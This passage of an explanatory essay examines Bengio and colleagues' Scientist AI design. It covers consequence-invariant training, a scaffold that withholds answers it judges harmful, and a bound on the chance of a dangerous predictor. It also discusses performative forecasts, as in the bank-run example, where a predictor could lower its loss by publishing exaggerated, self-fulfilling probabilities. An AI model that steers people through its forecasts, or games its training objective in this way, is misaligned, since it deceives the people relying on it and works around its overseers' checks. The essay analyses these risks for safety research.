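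This training would reach its lowest loss when the predictor's probabilities match the Bayesian posterior rather than the frequencies in the corpus. To calculate the posterior, you give every account of how the world works a starting probability, called its prior, which might be higher for simpler accounts. You then update on all the records by the rules of probability. Nobody can do this exactly for a problem this large, so the predictor can only approximate the posterior.

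### A popular myth and some accident records

Suppose a dataset contains 100 texts about broken mirrors, of which 70 claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck and 30 deny it. The dataset also includes accident records for people who have broken mirrors, and these records would be 50 times as likely if the myth were false as if it were true. A generous prior gives the myth even odds of being true.

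How much the texts should count depends on why people wrote them. If the 70 writers were all repeating an old saying, they might well have written the same thing whether or not it was true. Say that the 100 texts together are only twice as likely if the myth is true. The odds in its favour are then

1 × 2 × 1/50 = 1/25,

which is a probability of about 4%. The same predictor could still say that the next text about a broken mirror has a 70% chance of promising bad luck.

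Now suppose the predictor treats the writers as independent witnesses. Each text that promises bad luck multiplies the odds by 1.2, and each denial divides them by 1.2. There are 40 more promises than denials, so the odds become

1.2⁴⁰ × 1/50 ≈ 29,

which is a probability of about 97%. Labelling claims as claims is therefore not enough to protect the predictor from a popular myth. It also has to work out which claims come from the same source.

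Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to learn this kind of thing, because one fact can often explain many claims. If a compound is poisonous, that explains why doctors and manufacturers in different countries all say so. But Krestnikov's small networks mostly failed to favour the truth over one consistent error, although they did favour it over scattered errors. Scientist AI should do better when it has measurements to check a popular claim against. Without them, the simplest explanation for a myth's popularity might seem to be that the myth is true. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption that developers would have to test.

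It is also unclear whether the predictor would take "x is true" literally or as something closer to "reliable sources say x". Levinstein and Herrmann raised the same problem for truth directions. Bengio and colleagues reply that a deviant meaning would have to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions as well as the ordinary meaning does, which would usually take more information. They suggest testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

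### Training that ignores consequences

The other main requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, is that nothing in training may favour a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause. This applies to changes to the weights and to the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, as long as training never rewards it for producing those effects.

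Next-token training on a fixed corpus already comes close to meeting this requirement, but training on human approval violates it. A company would also violate it by training several predictors on fixed data and keeping the one customers liked best. Companies normally choose products this way, so the requirement would be hard for a business to follow.

Formally, the rule is a symmetry condition. Suppose two futures are equally probable given the past and the prior. If one predictor would bring about the first future and its mirror image would bring about the second, the rule requires training to treat the two predictors alike.

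Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't push the number towards +10 from both above and below, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10. But it can push the number towards 0, since swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. Symmetry therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. The training process must also be symmetrical, and a half-trained predictor may not be.

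### What the safety theorem assumes

Users would reach the predictor only through ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, which would control which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of some harm the designers had specified, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large. Any planning or tool use would also happen in this code, where people could inspect it.

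This arrangement fails if the predictor wrongly reports that dangerous answers are safe. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every step of training,

chance of having a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, among all the predictors that random starting weights could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

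The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. For a chatbot to damage the mental health of 100 users over 100 risky replies each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

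This figure is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. The figure is still much too reassuring, because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. For example, a predictor that had learned to treat any warm, supportive reply as harmless might make all 10,000 errors at once.

They argue that C should be small because training never rewards harm and could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can compute C or R in practice. Testers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but R might still be large if they found none.

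*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on a related result by Bengio and collaborators, raises the question of whether anyone can enforce the condition such a guarantee depends on without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to prove. The same question applies here, because assuming that C is small comes close to assuming that training won't produce a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also respond to the objection that a network might encode information that its outputs omit. The Explainer must write its explanations as sentences, and the probabilities of those sentences affect the final answer, so a false explanation should make the answers less consistent and raise the loss. They accept that this solves the problem only partly, because some of the information in a network may never be expressed in sentences. They also address the objection that many statements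 have no agreed truth value. They reply that "torture is wrong" can stay in the data as something people say, and they don't promise that the predictor would discover moral truths.

The announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the framework a "fundamental shift" in the development of safe AI (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). So far, the framework is only a specification. The paper lists what the rewriting program must do but gives no algorithm for it and reports no experiments. The accuracy argument assumes unlimited data and computing power.

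The posterior can also be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the evidence doesn't reveal. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that use the predictor.

Bengio has since extended the design to agents and believes it keeps its guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast. Wiblin also reports that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice and think it may arrive too late, because leading systems are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match. Catching up is harder because the design's predictor would not start from an existing language model. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as AI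 agents.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor could also steer events through forecasts that people act on. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. If depositors read that a run is likely, they withdraw their money, which makes the run more likely.

Suppose that a published forecast of a run would turn out to be accurate at either 5% or 60%. If the system publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it publishes 60%, enough of them panic to make the chance 60%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected losses differ:

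0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits.

If training scores the system on what happens after it publishes its forecast, it will favour 5%, because that forecast makes the world more predictable. Publishing 5% also happens to make the bank safer.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the luck runs the other way. (A prediction is "performative" if it affects what it predicts.) When a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p, the chance of a run becomes

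p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes itself true. The table shows what follows from these forecasts and two others.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 |

The loss is the same at 10% and 90%, so it gives the system no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. The forecast with the lowest loss is about 97%, which is inaccurate and nearly guarantees a run. Exaggerating lowers the loss because it pushes depositors towards a more predictable outcome, which more than makes up for the error.

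Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting their real probabilities, provided their forecasts don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do affect the outcome, every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a forecast that the forecaster doesn't believe. For yes-or-no questions, special rules can make the best forecast as close to honest as you like, but they penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others. No rule works in general for three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

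Another solution is to change how the system learns. It can publish a forecast, observe how often bank runs follow, move its next forecast to that frequency and repeat. Each update treats the observed frequency as fixed, so the system isn't rewarded for influencing it. In the newspaper example, a system that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and eventually settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it moves to 71.8% and settles at 90%. The system can therefore leave the bank with a 90% chance of a run without trying to cause one.

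The researcher Abram Demski explored this difference in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about an imaginary forecasting machine from the series *Partial Agency* (abramdemski, 2019). An intern in the story argues that the machine will have to choose among several self-confirming forecasts. A mathematician answers that the machine only adjusts its outputs to be more like what has happened, whereas a reinforcement learner would search for whatever earns the most reward. The machine's forecasts might cycle without ever settling on a self-confirming value.

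Training on old records alone neither rewards a model for exploiting such effects nor teaches it to ignore them. Whether it would exploit them when asked about a bank today depends on how it generalised.

### Choosing between 5% and 60%

Scientist AI is meant to remove the reward for influencing depositors. Events after a forecast can't change the predictor that made it, though developers may include the outcome as an ordinary record in a later version's training data.

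The predictor must also treat publishing a forecast as an action rather than as evidence. An independent analyst's forecast of a 60% chance of a run suggests that the bank is already in trouble. If the scaffold publishes the same forecast, the bank's accounts are no worse, and only what depositors do next can change. The scaffold can therefore use the predictor to estimate how likely a run would be after each possible forecast, and look for a forecast that would still be right once people had read it.

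Both 5% and 60% pass this test, so both are honest answers, and the scaffold has to choose between them by a rule that people have written down and can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could prefer the forecast with the lower chance of the specified harm. If that harm is a bank run, the scaffold publishes 5%. The system as a whole then has a preference about the bank, although the predictor still has none. This is better than a preference that training creates by accident, mainly because people can see the rule and argue about it, but someone has to decide which outcomes to prefer.

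The harder case is a bank for which only a 60% forecast of a run would prove accurate. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% if the system publishes nothing. The scaffold measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Publishing the 60% forecast would raise the log-odds from −2.2 to 0.4, an increase of 2.6. If the limit were 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the forecast, and depositors would get no warning.

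People might also learn that the system withholds answers when the news is bad, and its silence could then start the run. The predictor could account for this when estimating the effect of saying nothing. But Bengio and colleagues assume in their safety analysis that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.
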